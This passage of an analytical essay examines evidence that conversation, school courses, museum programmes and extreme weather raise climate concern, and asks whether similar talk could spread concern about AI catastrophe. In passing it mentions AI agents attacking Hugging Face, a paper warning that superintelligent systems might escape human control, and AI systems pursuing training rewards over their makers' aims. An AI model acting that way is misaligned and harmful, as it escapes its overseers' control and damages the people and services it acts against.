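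Some invented but ordinary numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose talk has no effect on perceived consensus, and perceived consensus has no effect on talk. Some people simply have a lasting interest in climate, which makes them both talk more and give higher estimates. Let talk and perceived consensus correlate at r = 0.2, whether researchers compare answers from the same survey or from surveys seven months apart. Let people's two estimates of agreement correlate at s = 0.6. In its simplest form, the model then gives earlier talk a coefficient of

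r(1 − s) / (1 − r²) = 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.96 = 0.083

If people's two reports of how often they talk correlate at 0.5, the same calculation has earlier perceived consensus predicting later talk with a coefficient of 0.104. Goldberg and colleagues reported 0.080 and 0.100. Stable differences between people could therefore produce both halves of the feedback loop without any influence in either direction. This does not show that the reported coefficients are spurious, because other correlations would give other results.

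With three or more surveys, researchers can test whether a person's estimate of scientific agreement rises above its usual level after months in which she talked about climate more than she normally does. Two surveys do not allow this. The coefficient therefore compares people who talked more in March with people who talked less, whether or not any of them had started talking more, although Goldberg described the result as the effect of an increase in discussion.

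Events between the surveys could also have biased the model's estimate. Goldberg told the Los Angeles Times that Pope Francis was giving speeches about climate change across the United States that year, and that public opinion shifted as people heard more about it in the media. People who already talked about climate in March probably paid more attention to those speeches. They may have learned about the scientific consensus from news coverage, and the model's estimate would have included that learning as an effect of their conversations.

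The study's measure of talk is also uncertain because it relies on self-reports. People remember conversations badly, and imprecise answers usually make a real relationship look weaker, so the true effect could be larger than 0.080 as well as smaller. The question also didn't cover what people said or who persuaded whom. A respondent may have learned about the consensus from a friend, or looked it up to win an argument with one. The panel links respondents' talk to their own beliefs, but campaigners mostly want to know how one person's remark affects another person.

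The evidence for the indirect effects is weaker than the evidence for the link between talk and perceived consensus. The proposed sequence has three stages, from talk to perceived consensus to worry, but the study had only two surveys. The model therefore relates perceived consensus to worry using answers from the same October questionnaire, and worry could equally have changed people's estimates of scientific agreement. The confidence intervals for the indirect effects also look too narrow. The first coefficient in the path could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.131. That range alone would let the indirect effect on belief that warming is happening vary from about 0.005 to 0.025, but the published interval is 0.013 to 0.016. If the published intervals are too narrow, there is less support for the finding that it works better to start the loop with talk than with information about the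 consensus.

### Experiments on perceived consensus

Experiments give better evidence that perceived consensus changes beliefs. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested messages about scientific agreement on a national sample of 1,104 people. Raising people's estimates of agreement made them more likely to believe in climate change. In what the researchers call the gateway belief model, people first correct their estimate of scientific agreement, then become surer of climate change and more worried about it, and then support public action more. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found in national samples that a message that included a number raised estimates of agreement more than one that didn't.

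*The gateway (mis)belief model* attributes the effect to a mental shortcut. Most people cannot check climate science themselves, so they assume that if the scientists agree, the scientists are right. The same shortcut leads people to doubt the science when they think scientists disagree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews studies in which estimates of agreement fell after people read claims from sceptical organisations, watched a video about a climate conspiracy, or read news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space.

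Three of Goldberg's co-authors, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, also published two relevant papers in 2019. One was a reply to Kerr and Wilson, who had questioned whether perceived consensus predicts later beliefs in panel data, and the other was a large replication of the gateway belief model. Both concern what happens after people change their estimate of scientific agreement, but neither tests whether a conversation with a sister changes that estimate. A sister may misremember the correct figure, which a researcher's message states clearly, or never mention it. The field programmes in the next section come closer to testing real conversations.

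### How large an AI experiment would have to be

Researchers planning an experiment on talk about AI catastrophe can still use Goldberg's coefficient to estimate how many people they would need if the effect is about as large as the one in the climate panel. They would ask a randomly chosen group to talk about AI catastrophe more often, then compare that group's beliefs with those of people they didn't ask.

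The calculation needs the effect in standard deviations, known as d. The paper doesn't report standard deviations for its questions, but recent survey answers give a reasonable estimate for the talk question. In April 2026, 4% answered often, 27% occasionally, 34% rarely and 35% never. Scored from 4 for often to 1 for never, these answers have an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.88. The 2015 figure was probably similar. One step up the scale is 1/0.88, or 1.13 standard deviations of talk. Multiplying by 0.080 gives d = 0.09.

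The 2 to 3 points in Goldberg's interview seem consistent with 0.09 standard deviations. If 2.5 points equal 0.09 standard deviations, the standard deviation of perceived consensus is about 28 points, which is believable for guesses on a scale from 0 to 100.

A common rule of thumb is that each group needs n = 16/d² people. This gives an experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. For d = 0.09 the rule gives nearly 2,000 people per group, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

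| Assumption | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the talking group moves up one step | 0.09 | 1,950 |
| The same, with the top of the confidence interval (0.131) | 0.15 | 730 |
| The same, with the bottom of the confidence interval (0.029) | 0.03 | 14,800 |
| The published coefficient, but only one person in three talks more | 0.03 | 17,500 |

The assumption that only some people comply is the most realistic, since many participants would promise to talk about AI catastrophe and then not do it. Researchers would also have to allow for dropout. If 28% of participants failed to answer the final survey, they would have to recruit about 2,700 people per group to end up with 1,950. They could reduce the required number by also asking about everyone's beliefs beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.6, controlling for the earlier ones would cut it by about a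 third.

An AI experiment might also find a larger effect, because fewer people have settled views on the subject. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require only 400 people per group. But the existing studies of conversations about AI catastrophe are far too small to detect an effect like the one in the climate panel. If the 89 people who answered both of Kestin and Soares's polls at Harvard were divided into two equal groups, a comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 or more.

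These numbers apply to an outcome such as perceived consensus. Researchers studying AI would also have to decide which expert opinion participants should learn, which is harder than recruiting them.

### What AI experts think

People discussing climate can pass on the short, accurate fact that about 97% of climate scientists agree. The nearest equivalent for AI used to be the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* presents it as a way to make concern about AI's most severe risks easier to voice. It served that purpose, and a worried person could point out that famous researchers and the heads of AI companies had signed it. But the signatures don't show what share of AI researchers would have signed if asked, and the statement gives no probability. It is also more than three years old.

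Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers took part. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") describes the results. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The jump in the median may exaggerate the change in opinion, since people tend to answer with round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%.

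The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. Researchers answered it in December 2024, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some experts have since become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, though his opinion does not show how the other respondents would answer today.

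Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. After removing those invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. If researchers who worry about catastrophe were more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, the figures are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives the example of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought they assumed an existential threat. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the method is. The latest survey also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its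 list. This could bias the results in either direction.

Wording affects the answers as well. The researchers thought there was an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Asked instead about the year when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two achievements are similar, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Its figures on extinction might also have been very different if the question had been worded differently.

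Individual estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from public figures ranging from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are second-hand and don't all refer to the same event or period. Still, leading climate scientists disagree far less about whether humans are warming the planet.

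The most prominent recent statement of concern is a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026). They warn that AI systems may soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that each generation could speed up the next, so that years of progress take months. Their argument starts from the companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. Because companies can run many copies of a system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

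The paper says that superintelligent systems might then escape human control irreversibly, and it calls for governments to place auditors inside AI companies and prepare ways to slow or stop development. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most famous researchers, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the company authors signed in a personal capacity. InfoCom also reports that the authors consider such an explosion uncertain, because shortages of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could all prevent it.

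The paper is useful to someone explaining the danger to a friend because it describes a mechanism. It is much weaker as evidence of expert agreement because, like the 2023 statement, it shows the beliefs of people who chose to take part. LeCun, whom journalists often group with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in it, as HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* ("The 'godfathers of AI' worry that the technology will undergo a dangerous 'explosion'") points out.

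### Whether a serious chance is enough

People who want action on AI catastrophe can reply that they need agreement that the danger is too large to ignore, not that disaster will happen. If half of the builders who inspected Sam's chimney thought it had at least a 10% chance of falling through his bedroom ceiling this winter, he would move the bed without waiting for the other half to agree.

Some evidence supports the reply. Half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton recently told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

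A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also seems to help. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning in between. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a week of severe cyberattacks could meet the definition without killing anyone. IDM also mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%.

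The reply is a reasonable argument about what to do, but it does not show that Goldberg's mechanism would work for AI risk. Consensus messages on climate work by telling people that almost every expert shares one view. A message that 51% of AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more also implies that 49% put it lower. Even the 72% who want more safety research fall 25 points short of the climate figure, and many of them may want it because of other harms. In the same survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, while fewer than half were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers also disagreed about the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential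 risk as their main concern when asked an open question. These findings are compatible, since a person can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry mostly about deepfakes.

It is also unclear whether hearing what AI researchers think would make a listener more or less worried. Climate messages correct a large misperception about how much scientists agree. If Sam thinks that hardly any AI researchers take extinction seriously, learning that half of them put the chance at 10% or more should worry him. But if he has spent September reading extinction warnings from the "godfathers" of AI, he may already assume that nearly all researchers take it seriously, and the true figure could reassure him. A survey could easily ask the public to guess the share, which would show whether there is a misperception for conversation to correct.

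The AI figure is hard to repeat accurately because Ruth has to get two percentages right, the share of researchers and the chance they give. She might tell Sam that half the experts expect AI to kill everyone, or that 10% of experts are worried, and both claims are false. Even if she gets it right, Sam may take it to mean a 90% chance that things will be fine. Careless retelling distorts the climate figure much less, because "nearly all the scientists agree" is close enough.

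If Sam asks what the other researchers think about AI catastrophe, an honest answer has to include those who consider the danger tiny. Giving both sides a fair hearing is accurate here, whereas giving sceptics equal space in climate coverage misrepresents the science. But a fair hearing may still lower Sam's estimate of how much researchers agree, as misleading balance did in the climate studies.

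Some advocates would answer that the sceptical half know less about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments could make people worry, or people who are already worried could be more likely to seek them out. A friend who hears that the doubters are merely uninformed may also suspect that someone is choosing the experts to suit the conclusion.

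### Testing what people do with expert opinion

A brief search found no experiment that told the public what AI experts think and measured the effect, though one may well exist. The nearest work tests other kinds of message. The University of Zurich headline experiment, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, did not give participants a figure for expert agreement. It had more than 10,000 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. A sample that size would be enough to detect even quite small effects of telling people what experts think.

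Researchers could first ask people to guess what share of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. They could then tell one randomly chosen group the correct share, show another the full spread of estimates from near zero to near certainty, and tell a third nothing. Everyone would report their worry immediately and again a month later. A clear written message should change people's estimates more than a conversation would, so the groups could probably be smaller than the 1,950 that Goldberg's coefficient suggests. The researchers could also ask people in the first group to explain the finding to a relative, then ask the relative what the experts think.

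## Field programmes that raised climate talk

The panel study could only compare people who already talked more with people who talked less. A stronger test is to start conversations that would not otherwise have happened and see what changes. Lawson et al. came close to this in *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (2019), where they gave schoolchildren in coastal North Carolina a climate course and measured whether the children's parents became more concerned.

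### A school course and the parents at home

The researchers invited 100 middle school science teachers, and 26 committed to the whole study. They randomly chose 13 to teach the course in the first year, while the other 13 taught their usual lessons. Five teachers withdrew because the schools lost so much teaching time to Hurricane Matthew in October 2016. Fifteen teachers stayed for both years, and all of them taught the course in the second year.

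The pupils were 10 to 14 years old. In class they learned how weather differs from climate, how both affect local wildlife, how wildlife managers adapt and what individuals can do. They also did a field project with a local organisation, wrote a blog post and interviewed a parent about how the weather had changed. The parents never met a teacher or researcher as part of the course.

Questionnaires were answered in the autumn and again in late spring by 292 parents from 238 families, 199 with a child who took the course and 93 without. The questionnaire measured concern about climate change on a scale from −8 to +8. Concern rose in both groups, but children who took the course gained 2.05 points more than other children, and their parents gained 4.29 points more than other parents. Lawson reports that conservatives, who started with the least concern, gained more than other parents, that fathers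 gained more than mothers, and that daughters influenced their parents more than sons did.

The survey also asked how often the family had discussed climate change at home, on a five-step scale. Each extra step went with a further rise of 0.4 points in the parent's concern. But the researchers used family discussion only to help predict concern, and did not report whether the course increased discussion. The interview should have produced at least one conversation per family, but whether families discussed the subject again afterwards is unknown.

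### How far to trust the numbers

The effect on parents is surprisingly large. If the published standard deviation of 2.87 points describes the spread among parents, their gain of 4.29 points is about 1.5 standard deviations. By comparison, a one-step increase in talk in Goldberg's panel predicted a change of 0.09. A year of lessons should have a larger effect than a little extra talk, but it is odd that parents, who did not take the course, gained twice as much as their children.

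The study's design could explain part of this. Every class took the course in the second year, so only comparisons within the first year are randomized. The published analysis combines both years and adjusts for the year. Parents also responded in only 43% of households, and these may have been the parents whose children came home eager to talk about the subject. Households that returned only one of the two questionnaires did not differ significantly in concern from those that returned both, but the researchers could not check those that returned neither.

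The differences between groups of parents are less certain than the main result. In the regression, the estimated rise in a parent's concern for each point of increase in the child's was 0.122 higher for conservatives than for other parents (standard error 0.069) and 0.239 higher for daughters than for sons (standard error 0.170). An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, and these are 1.8 and 1.4 times theirs. But the paper gives P values of 0.032 and 0.041, which would make both significant. Either the table contains errors or the P values come from a different calculation.

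Conservative parents' concern also had more room to rise. In the regression, among parents who started out equally concerned, conservatives gained more than the rest only if their child's concern rose by more than about 2.6 points. The safest reading is that conservative parents did not resist their children's influence, which is still notable on such a partisan subject.

Lawson attributes the parents' change entirely to the children's growing concern. But in the same regression, the course still adds 1.57 points to a parent's concern after controlling for the change in the child's. Perhaps the interview affected some parents whose child was no more worried than before, since a father who explains to his daughter how summers have changed since he was a boy may persuade himself.

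### Zoos and aquariums with trained staff

The second programme, the National Network for Ocean and Climate Change Interpretation, taught adults to talk to other adults about climate. Led by the New England Aquarium, it began training staff from American zoos, aquariums and similar museums in 2011. Each institution sent two educators to three workshops over six months. They learned to open with a value that visitors share, to use simple comparisons such as a "heat-trapping blanket" for carbon dioxide, and to encourage discussion and community action. The organisers made visitors' ability to talk about climate a main goal because they saw talk as the groundwork for community action.

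*Climate Change Education at Nature-Based Museums* (Swim, Geiger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the museum programme worked by surveying 1,169 American adults in 2014 and 1,426 in 2016. It compared people who had visited a participating museum in the past year with people who had visited a museum outside the programme and people who had visited none. Six questions measured what the paper calls hope, which is close to self-efficacy and means whether respondents felt able to discuss climate change and could see ways of doing it. The average hope score across the sample was near zero.

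| Group | Score on a climate knowledge test | Hope about discussing climate |
|---|---|---|
| No museum visit | 45% | −0.22 |
| Visited a museum outside the programme | 55% | −0.21 |
| Visited a participating museum | 58% | 0.23 |

People who had visited a museum outside the programme knew more about climate than people who had visited none, but felt no more able to discuss it. Visitors to participating museums knew hardly more than visitors to other museums, but felt considerably more able to discuss climate. Facts alone don't seem to give people the confidence to talk. Hearing someone explain the subject well, in words that are easy to repeat, may help more.

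The researchers did not assign visitors to museums, though, and visitors to participating museums were younger, more liberal and more likely to belong to an ethnic minority. The differences in results remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and concern about the environment, but people who like discussing climate might still choose different museums for reasons the surveys did not record. The museums also chose whether to join. In a separate survey of 81 zoos and aquariums, 96% of participating institutions called climate education important, compared with 62% of non-participating ones.

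Swim and colleagues asked how often people discussed climate change or ocean acidification with friends and family, but combined the answers with those about four other activities, such as donating money and voting on climate grounds. Visitors to participating museums scored highest on the combined measure. The article gives no separate figure for conversation, so the higher score could come mostly from donations or votes.

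*Catalyzing public engagement with climate change* (2017), a larger study, compared presentations given before and after the presenters took the training, using surveys of 7,285 visitors at 117 institutions. Visitors who heard a trained presenter reported greater understanding, more hope and stronger intentions to take part in community action. The same programme supplied both sets of presentations, so these differences are less likely to be the result of enthusiastic museums attracting enthusiastic visitors. But visitors reported their intentions right after a talk, and people can easily forget such intentions soon after they leave.

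In *Creating a climate for change* (2017), Geiger, Swim and Fraser tested whether knowledge leads to confidence. Dayton, Scherkoske and colleagues describe the experiment in *Evaluation of online training to promote peer diffusion of climate change activism*. People already concerned about climate change watched three short videos from the New England Aquarium, which explained how it works and gave examples of solutions. The results suggested that learning about the subject raised self-efficacy, which in turn made people more willing to discuss climate change.

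### A trial in which confidence rose and talk did not

Dayton and colleagues then tested whether more confident people talk more. In August 2022 they randomly assigned American adults to a short online course on talking to friends and family about climate activism or a course of the same length on promoting COVID-19 vaccination. The climate course explained why, how and with whom to talk, and how to use social media. Participants finished by planning their next conversation, and received messages and graphics to share. A month later, 622 people completed a follow-up survey.

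The course made people feel more able to start such conversations. It had no significant effect on how often they talked about climate action or took part in it.

This is the most important result for anyone planning to train people to discuss AI, but the trial could have missed a modest effect. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a trial with two groups of about 311 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone had talked in the past month, that is around 10 percentage points. An increase from one conversation a month to four would not have counted as a change. The training was also easy to forget. A month later, only half the climate group could say which course they had taken.

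Most families may be quiet about climate change for reasons other than low confidence. Hill's *Americans Feel Most Comfortable Talking About Climate Change With Friends and Family* reports a poll for the environmental group ecoAmerica in which 67% of Americans were comfortable discussing climate change with family, 64% with friends and only 29% with co-workers. Far fewer than two-thirds of Americans discuss global warming even occasionally, so comfort is not enough if they lack an occasion to talk. The North Carolina interview gave families an occasion because children had to do it for homework.

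Practice seems to help those who do feel uneasy. *Experience Matters*, by Geiger, Swim and colleagues, reports three studies with 2,066 participants in total. In one (described in a research summary by Geiger, Swim and Mallett), 192 students predicted how a seven-minute small-group conversation about climate would feel, then had the conversation and found it less uncomfortable than they expected. In another, students discussed either climate change or racism for 90 minutes, and two weeks later they expected less discomfort from discussing the same topic again. Greater self-efficacy explained the link between having discussed a topic and dreading it less.

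The result held for racism as well as climate, so it is a good candidate for transfer to AI catastrophe. However, the students talked to other students, and a university-organised discussion with classmates is easier to move on from than one with a brother. The researchers also did not report whether the students talked more after they went home.

### What children could teach their parents about AI

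Parents' trust in their children is the part of the North Carolina programme that depends least on climate. Lawson cites research in which children influenced their parents' views of sexual orientation, and in which school or Girl Scout programmes on floods and energy use changed what parents knew or did. Lawson also mentions Bob Inglis, a Republican former congressman from South Carolina who changed his mind about climate under his son's influence. Parents who listen to their children on all these subjects will probably listen to them about AI too.

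Many children would also start with some standing as experts on AI. Young adults use chatbots far more than older people do, and a twelve-year-old may well know more about them than her grandfather does, though perhaps not more than a mother who uses one at work all day. But the child's experience only equips her to teach how to get a good answer and which mistakes to look out for. Using a chatbot doesn't teach her how companies test their systems or why an AI system might evade human control, just as living on the coast doesn't teach a child why the sea is rising. She would need a lesson for that. Without one, she is as likely to reassure her parents as to worry them, and the conversation may turn to whether she uses a chatbot to write her school essays.

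The interview would be harder to adapt to AI risk. Suppose Sam's daughter is in one of these classes and asks him whether the weather has changed since he was her age. He can tell her about the pond that used to freeze. If she asks him whether a computer has ever done something he couldn't stop, he will probably describe something minor, such as a problem with the printer. He could also talk about how much he now leaves to machines, such as finding his way across town, and she could then explain that companies are handing over much larger jobs. That might be a good conversation, but she would have to make the connection to catastrophe herself, whereas in the climate interview it comes from Sam's own memories.

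Lawson expects the results to carry over best to other coastal areas exposed to rising seas and stronger storms, and calls for tests in places where climate change is harder to see, such as inland areas with drought. AI catastrophe is harder to see than climate change in either setting. The lessons used local animals and weather because people take more interest in climate change when it concerns where they live. A nearby data centre would make AI a local issue, but mainly because of its noise and electricity use.

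The course also had reliable material to teach. North Carolina's climate office, its wildlife agency, university staff and teachers had together developed the original lessons, which fitted the state's science standards. A similar group could probably agree on a lesson about how companies train AI systems, and on an account of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It would struggle to agree on what to tell a class about the chance of catastrophe. A child who tells a parent that nobody knows is less likely to change the parent's mind than one who reports a finding.

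One objection to copying the programme, even if it would work, is that part of its effect on parents came through children becoming more worried. An AI course that worked the same way would make twelve-year-olds more afraid of mass death, with little they could do about it. The climate pupils at least had a field project to work on. Since parents' concern seems to have risen partly for other reasons, an AI course might do better to focus on the interview and have pupils collect their parents' opinions without trying to alarm either generation. It is unknown whether that would change parents' concern.

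### Whether a speaker can name a useful response

Low confidence in their own knowledge is also a problem for adults who want to discuss AI. The aquarium programme gave its presenters comparisons that listeners could remember and pass on. A speaker on AI could say that a pupil who is marked only on the exam will learn to pass the exam, and that AI systems likewise pursue whatever their training rewards, which may differ from what their makers wanted. This comparison is short enough for a listener to repeat. But the aquarium programme drew on tests of which explanations improved people's understanding, and listeners may not be able to pass on an untested explanation of AI accurately, even if it sounds good to the person who made it up.

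A speaker must also expect the question "So what should we do?" The aquarium programme's designers thought that many climate campaigns answered it badly. Changing light bulbs seems too small for the problem, and changing national policy seems beyond most museum visitors. The designers therefore recommended community action, which visitors can join and which is large enough to matter. NAAEE, a North American association of environmental educators, reports in *The Disconnection Between Educator Perceptions and Audience Expectations of Climate Change Education* that visitors would like programmes to focus on concrete ways to respond.

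AI catastrophe has few responses of that middle size. A town can put solar panels on its school, but it can't make a company in San Francisco test its systems more carefully. The remaining responses are mostly political. Dayton and colleagues asked their participants about writing to officials, voting, signing petitions, donating, volunteering and attending protests, all of which are open to someone worried about AI. So Ruth can name something to do, but Sam may or may not believe that it helps, which is response efficacy. He might think a letter is worth writing because governments could supervise a handful of companies, or he might think the companies will go ahead whatever he writes.

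The evidence that people need a useful response before they will talk is not strong. Tian and colleagues linked response efficacy to more discussion, but a single survey cannot show which came first. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) reports a better test, which compared 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Some emphasised that the participants' actions would have an impact, some encouraged thinking about the future, and some made climate change feel relevant to participants or to people they knew. Those that stressed its relevance to people the participants knew did most to motivate them to share news articles about it. Sharing an article is less demanding than having a conversation, but it also raises the subject with others. If the result transfers, Ruth may do better to explain why AI matters to people Sam cares about than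 to look for the perfect petition.

The North Carolina design would suit a trial of an AI course, as long as the researchers asked about talk at home before and after the course and reported it as a result. The trial would have to be much larger, because detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 400 families in each arm. Lawson's study obtained about ten families from each group of pupils, so the two arms would need some 80 teachers. The North Carolina researchers invited 100 teachers and had 21 left after the first withdrawals, so a one-year trial would have to start with nearly 400 invitations. Keeping the comparison classes on their usual lessons until the trial ended would avoid the problem with the second year. A third set of classes could do the parent interview without the lessons, to show whether parents change their minds because of what the child has learned or because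 someone at home asked them a question.

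## Talk after extreme weather and after AI incidents

In the North Carolina course, a homework assignment gave families an occasion to talk about climate change. Hot weather can do the same without a teacher. Everyone in a town has felt the same heat, so a speaker can assume the listener noticed it too, and mentioning it doesn't commit either of them to an opinion. The speaker can then bring up climate change if the listener seems willing, or keep talking about the weather.

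Weather leads to a conversation about climate change only if someone notices that the weather is unusual and then connects it with climate change. Researchers have studied both steps, but have mostly measured beliefs or public debate and rarely counted conversations at home.

### Fifteen communities after a disaster

A team led by Hilary Boudet of Oregon State University made the closest study of discussion after extreme weather events. The team used national disaster databases to find counties hit by such events between 2012 and 2015 (Giordono, Boudet and Zanocco, 2021, *This year's extreme fires and floods may change what Americans think*). They chose 15 communities in 13 states, with populations from 19,000 to 5 million. Each community's event had killed at least four people and received local newspaper coverage.

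The researchers read 4,610 newspaper articles and 203 opinion pieces from the year after each event. They also interviewed 164 people, including elected officials, emergency staff and religious leaders. To measure discussion, they counted how many interviewees, articles, local leaders or organisations, and local projects connected the event to climate change.

Nine of the 15 communities studied had publicly discussed the connection between their extreme weather event and climate change, according to Oregon State University's *Partisanship and event characteristics shape climate change discussions after extreme weather* (2019). Discussion was more likely when scientists were fairly certain that climate change had played a part in the event, particularly in places that leaned Democratic or had highly educated residents. Even in those nine, climate change was often a marginal subject, and people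 talked far more about the emergency response and the local economy.

Tact seems to have kept some people quiet about climate change after disasters. *Do extreme weather events spur local discussion and action about climate change?* reports that some interviewees thought raising it during the recovery could look like using a tragedy for political ends. The paper suggests that conversations might go better in places that a disaster narrowly missed, where people saw the damage but are not grieving. It also describes Richland, South Carolina, where people talked more about climate change after the 2015 floods despite a strong reluctance to say "global warming".

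Fifteen cases are too few to separate the influence of scientific certainty from that of politics or education. Every event was deadly, so the study also cannot show how much people discuss climate change after an ordinary hot week, when nobody has died and tact is less of an obstacle. It measured only public discussion, and families in a town whose newspaper never mentioned climate change may still have talked about it at home.

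### Warm days and belief in global warming

Smaller changes in the weather can also affect what people say they believe. In *Local Warming*, Li, Johnson and Zaval (2011) asked Americans and Australians what they thought about global warming and whether that day was warmer or colder than usual. Those who thought it was warmer believed more in global warming and were more concerned about it. The researchers call this attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question (is the planet warming?) answer an easier one (is it warm today?).

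About 1,200 people took part in the three studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some People's Climate Beliefs Shift With Weather*. In one of them, participants could give part of their fee to a climate charity. In *Today's Weather Affects Attitudes on Global Warming*, Bryner reports that 63% of those who found the day much warmer than usual gave something, compared with 24% of those who found it much colder. Donations averaged $2.04 in the first group and 48 cents in the second.

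However, the researchers asked people how warm the day felt rather than assigning them to warm or cold days, and people who already worry about global warming may be quicker to notice heat. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change*, a review, concludes that such studies cannot establish cause, although Li and colleagues used a statistical method to rule out some other explanations.

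Live Science's *Why Weather Affects Climate Change Belief* describes an experiment from a later set of studies led by Zaval. About 300 people unscrambled sentences about heat, cold or a neutral topic before answering questions on climate. Those given the heat sentences became more concerned. This is better evidence that thoughts of heat can cause concern, but unscrambling sentences is very different from living through a heatwave, and psychologists have often failed to reproduce experiments that use a few words to influence people's opinions.

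The effect probably also works in reverse. Carbon Brief's *New studies explore conscious and unconscious links between weather and climate change* quotes Zaval telling Climate News Network that people who find the day unusually cold may believe less in global warming. If so, a cold spring could undo some of the belief gained during a hot summer.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

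*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles on whether people who experience extreme or unusual weather think differently about climate change. The average correlation was 0.098, so experience accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's views. Simpler methods of averaging gave correlations of 0.05 to 0.06.

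The true correlation may be even lower than 0.098. Xia and colleagues found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than null ones. Correlations were also higher in studies that relied on people's own reports of the weather, and people concerned about climate change may remember the weather differently. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* notes that in a review of 73 earlier papers, null results were especially common among the studies best designed to show causation.

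Researchers disagree on which kinds of weather matter. Xia and colleagues found weak but significant correlations for floods, droughts and unusual temperatures. *Enduring Extremes?*, which matched a national survey to weather records, found no link with climate beliefs for floods, hurricanes or tornadoes. Inside Climate News' *Many People Aren't Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather* mentions a 2024 study in which only fires had a significant effect, and the effect was small. If weather strongly changed people's minds, these results would probably be more alike.

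*Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026), a working paper, has the best evidence on how long the effect lasts. It uses a British survey in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly, with interviews spread evenly over the year, so some people happened to answer just after a spell of heat that was extreme for their neighbourhood and the time of year. Their concern about climate was higher by about 3% of the average score, and the increase faded within two to three months. It was concentrated among people who had been less concerned beforehand.

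Repeated heat did not lead to lasting concern. Between two rounds of the survey about six years apart, climate concern rose overall, but it rose about 2 points less (on a 0 to 100 scale) among people who had lived through the most unusual heat than among comparable people who had not. The gap was largest among homeowners and people who were already concerned. Sansone suggests that those with the most to lose play down the danger to calm themselves, but describes the evidence as suggestive. People may also get used to hot weather.

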